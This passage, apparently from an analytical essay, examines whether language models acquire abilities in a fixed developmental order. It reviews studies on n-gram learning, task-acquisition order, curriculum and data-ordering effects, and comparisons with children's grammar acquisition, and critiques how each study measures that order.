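Complete knowledge of trigrams therefore nearly includes complete knowledge of bigrams. Learning bigrams first isn't quite logically necessary, because a network doesn't learn complete tables and could learn a few thousand common trigrams, such as "as well as", before most bigrams. But a trigram can never occur more often than the bigrams inside it, so a network that needs a certain number of examples will usually learn the bigrams first.

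The way Michaelov and colleagues calculated n-gram probabilities adds more overlap. Many five-word sequences never occur even in a huge collection of text, so for those they used the last four words and multiplied the result by 0.4, repeating this until they found a sequence that did occur. If only the last two words ever occurred together, the "5-gram" score is the bigram probability multiplied by 0.064. A model that knows only bigrams will match many such scores. This shortening was unavoidable when the tested word was the fifth in its sentence, because the researchers had removed every opening that occurred in the training text. The shortening can't easily explain why the peaks come in order, but it makes the periods harder to separate.

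Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive influence on the phases, whatever the architecture. That seems right for n-grams, but it makes their order a fact about text at least as much as about how networks develop. Other sequences leave more room for a different order:

| Usual order | Does the later ability contain the earlier one? | What a reversal would suggest |
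|---|---|---|
| Bigrams, then trigrams | Nearly | Probably a fault in the measurement |
| Previous-token heads, then induction heads | Yes, in the usual circuit | The network has found a different mechanism |
| Common n-grams, then induction heads | No | The order depends on the data or the architecture |
| Naming capital cities, then multi-step arithmetic | No | The order depends on the data or the architecture |

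### The order of 91 small tasks

The last example in the table comes from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which covers both kinds of sequence. The researchers tested models from four families during training, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and different training data. They used 91 tasks, of which 53 were simple, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 combined simple operations, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

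With a threshold of 80%, the order of the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, followed by many simple operations on letters and words. Simple facts about the world came later, and multi-step arithmetic later still.

The combined tasks should form measurement sequences, since the researchers built them from the simple ones. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it came before one component, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving the first letter of something. The tests may partly explain this, because the published example for the simple task asks for the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while those for the combined tasks start from a single word, which could be easier.

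A model might also learn to turn "run" into "RUNNING" directly, without performing two operations, a possibility Brainerd's argument doesn't cover. The combined task would then contain the simple tasks only in the researchers' description.

The order of unrelated tasks is more informative, but it depends heavily on how researchers decide when a model has learned each one. When *What do Language Models Learn and When?* instead used the point where a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53. At 80% of the best score it was 0.50, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. The researchers suspect that weak models reach such a relative threshold early without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, because a model whose best score is very low can reach half of it while still doing the task badly.

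But a fixed threshold can exaggerate the agreement, because the researchers put all the tasks a model never learned in joint last place. If two models both fail to learn the same 40 tasks out of 100, and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation would still be about 0.77. Calculating the correlation only for tasks that both models learn would show how much of the reported agreement is about order, rather than about which tasks are too hard.

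### Changing the order of the data

Piaget required the order of stages to hold in every environment. Most of the runs described so far used random samples of ordinary text throughout training, so their environments were fairly similar. Changing the data used early in training is a harder test.

The test can't allow every possible change, though. A researcher can make a model learn French after arithmetic just by withholding French until the end. If such cases count, hardly any order will survive except those that logic guarantees. It is more useful to ask whether an order survives when the network sees the same material in a different sequence, or sees some of everything from the start.

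*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) came closest to this test. Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, cut into samples of 2,048 tokens and presented in four orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the same samples by the age at which people learn the words in them, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They then fitted one hidden Markov model with five states to the weight statistics of the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders.

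The runs went through the same sequence of states whatever the order of the training data, but the time they spent in each state changed. Runs on data sorted by word frequency spent more time in the second state, while runs on the other two sorted orders spent more time in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting the data doesn't create new phases, at least in a model with five states.

This is some evidence for a robust order, but the test was lenient. If the five states are slices of a steady change, as some of those in PolyPythias may be, every run has to pass through them in order, just as a growing child reaches 100 centimetres before 110. This would be much like a measurement sequence, with the overlap coming from the scale instead of the abilities. Fitting the same five states to all the runs also makes an unusual phase in one ordering harder to spot. Elgaar and Amiri trained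 another model with the verb-variety order reversed, but didn't include it in the HMM.

Their other measurements did show a difference. With random ordering, models of up to 160 million parameters went through a late period in which a few directions came to dominate the weights of the output layer, and the loss got worse at about the same time. The sorted runs largely avoided this. If the deterioration counted as a stage, whether a small model went through it would depend on the order of the data. The difference had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters.

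Sorting also affected particular skills. The verb-variety order raised accuracy on one kind of question in BLiMP by about 9 percentage points on average, while the word-frequency order lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers (such as "at most") by about 14 points. These scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the skills appeared in a different order. The cause is also uncertain, because sorting changes the mix of sources over the course of training. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put much of the computer code early and many of the web pages late.

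Most other experiments on data order test whether it improves the final result. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found that networks learn examples in a highly consistent order, and that sorting the examples by difficulty helps only marginally on standard benchmarks. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), sorting text by hand hasn't consistently helped in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Orderings based on the model's own predictions have had substantial effects. But a small effect on final scores is weak evidence of a fixed sequence, because two networks could reach the same score after learning things in different orders.

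The order of the data can also change what a network retains. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people and networks learned a rule that had exceptions. Networks that went from complex to simple material scored about 13 percentage points lower on the exceptions than networks that had no curriculum, while those that went from simple to complex scored about 2 points higher overall. The researchers suggest that the networks may have forgotten more than the people did. If so, an ability can appear and then largely disappear, so we can't tell from the order in which abilities first appear which will last.

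A researcher could try to impose an unusual order directly. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) adjusts a model's data so that the model follows the path an earlier model took, and tests whether this makes training more efficient. The same technique could push a model towards the reverse of that path. If the model still learned the skills in the usual order, this would be much better evidence that the order comes from the network rather than the data.

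Researchers could first test whether the usual order is necessary by studying induction heads. They could train a transformer on random tokens followed by an exact repetition, where n-gram frequencies are useless, and then switch to ordinary text. Induction heads would probably form before the model learned any n-grams. If the model ended up with much the same abilities as a normally trained one, the usual order would be a result of the text rather than a necessity. Changing the network can also produce an unusual order. For example, BERT models with suppressed syntactic attention improved on long extracts before short ones.

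### Do networks follow the same order as children?

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds and tested them on 96 linguistic tasks every 100 steps. They recorded when each model reached 90% of its final accuracy on each task. All the models learned to do better than chance on 64 of the tasks, and the orders in which they learned those tasks had an average correlation of 0.74. Even if every network learned in the same order, children might learn in a different one.

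The tasks overlapped heavily in time. The researchers divided them into early, middle and late groups, and in each group 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning, as opposed to sequential learning, in which a model starts learning a harder skill only after it has finished learning the easier ones. Skills can therefore be completed in a fixed order without being learned in separate stages.

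The researchers compared the models with earlier data on the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged between 18 months and 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses. The researchers tested whether the models made verbs agree with their subjects in the same three constructions. In 46 of the 48 models, the order matched the children's.

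They calculate that the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 10³⁶, but this treats the 48 models as independent trials. The models had the same architecture and training text, so they were likely to share an order whether or not it matched the children's. Three items have six possible orders, so a shared order picked at random would have a one in six chance of matching the children's.

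The models may also have learned something different from what the children learned. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can get the verb right by matching it to the nearer noun, "lady". That method fails in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". On sentences like the second, the models never did better than chance with relative clauses and barely reached chance with questions. They reached the third item in the sequence without the grammar it was supposed to represent. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75% on these sentences, so the failure isn't inherent in the architecture.

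A later comparison of vocabulary, *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025), was less favourable. It found that models learned words in ways that were "far from human-like across the board", even when they were trained on conversations between young children and their caregivers. However, that collection differed greatly in size from the other two in the study, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.
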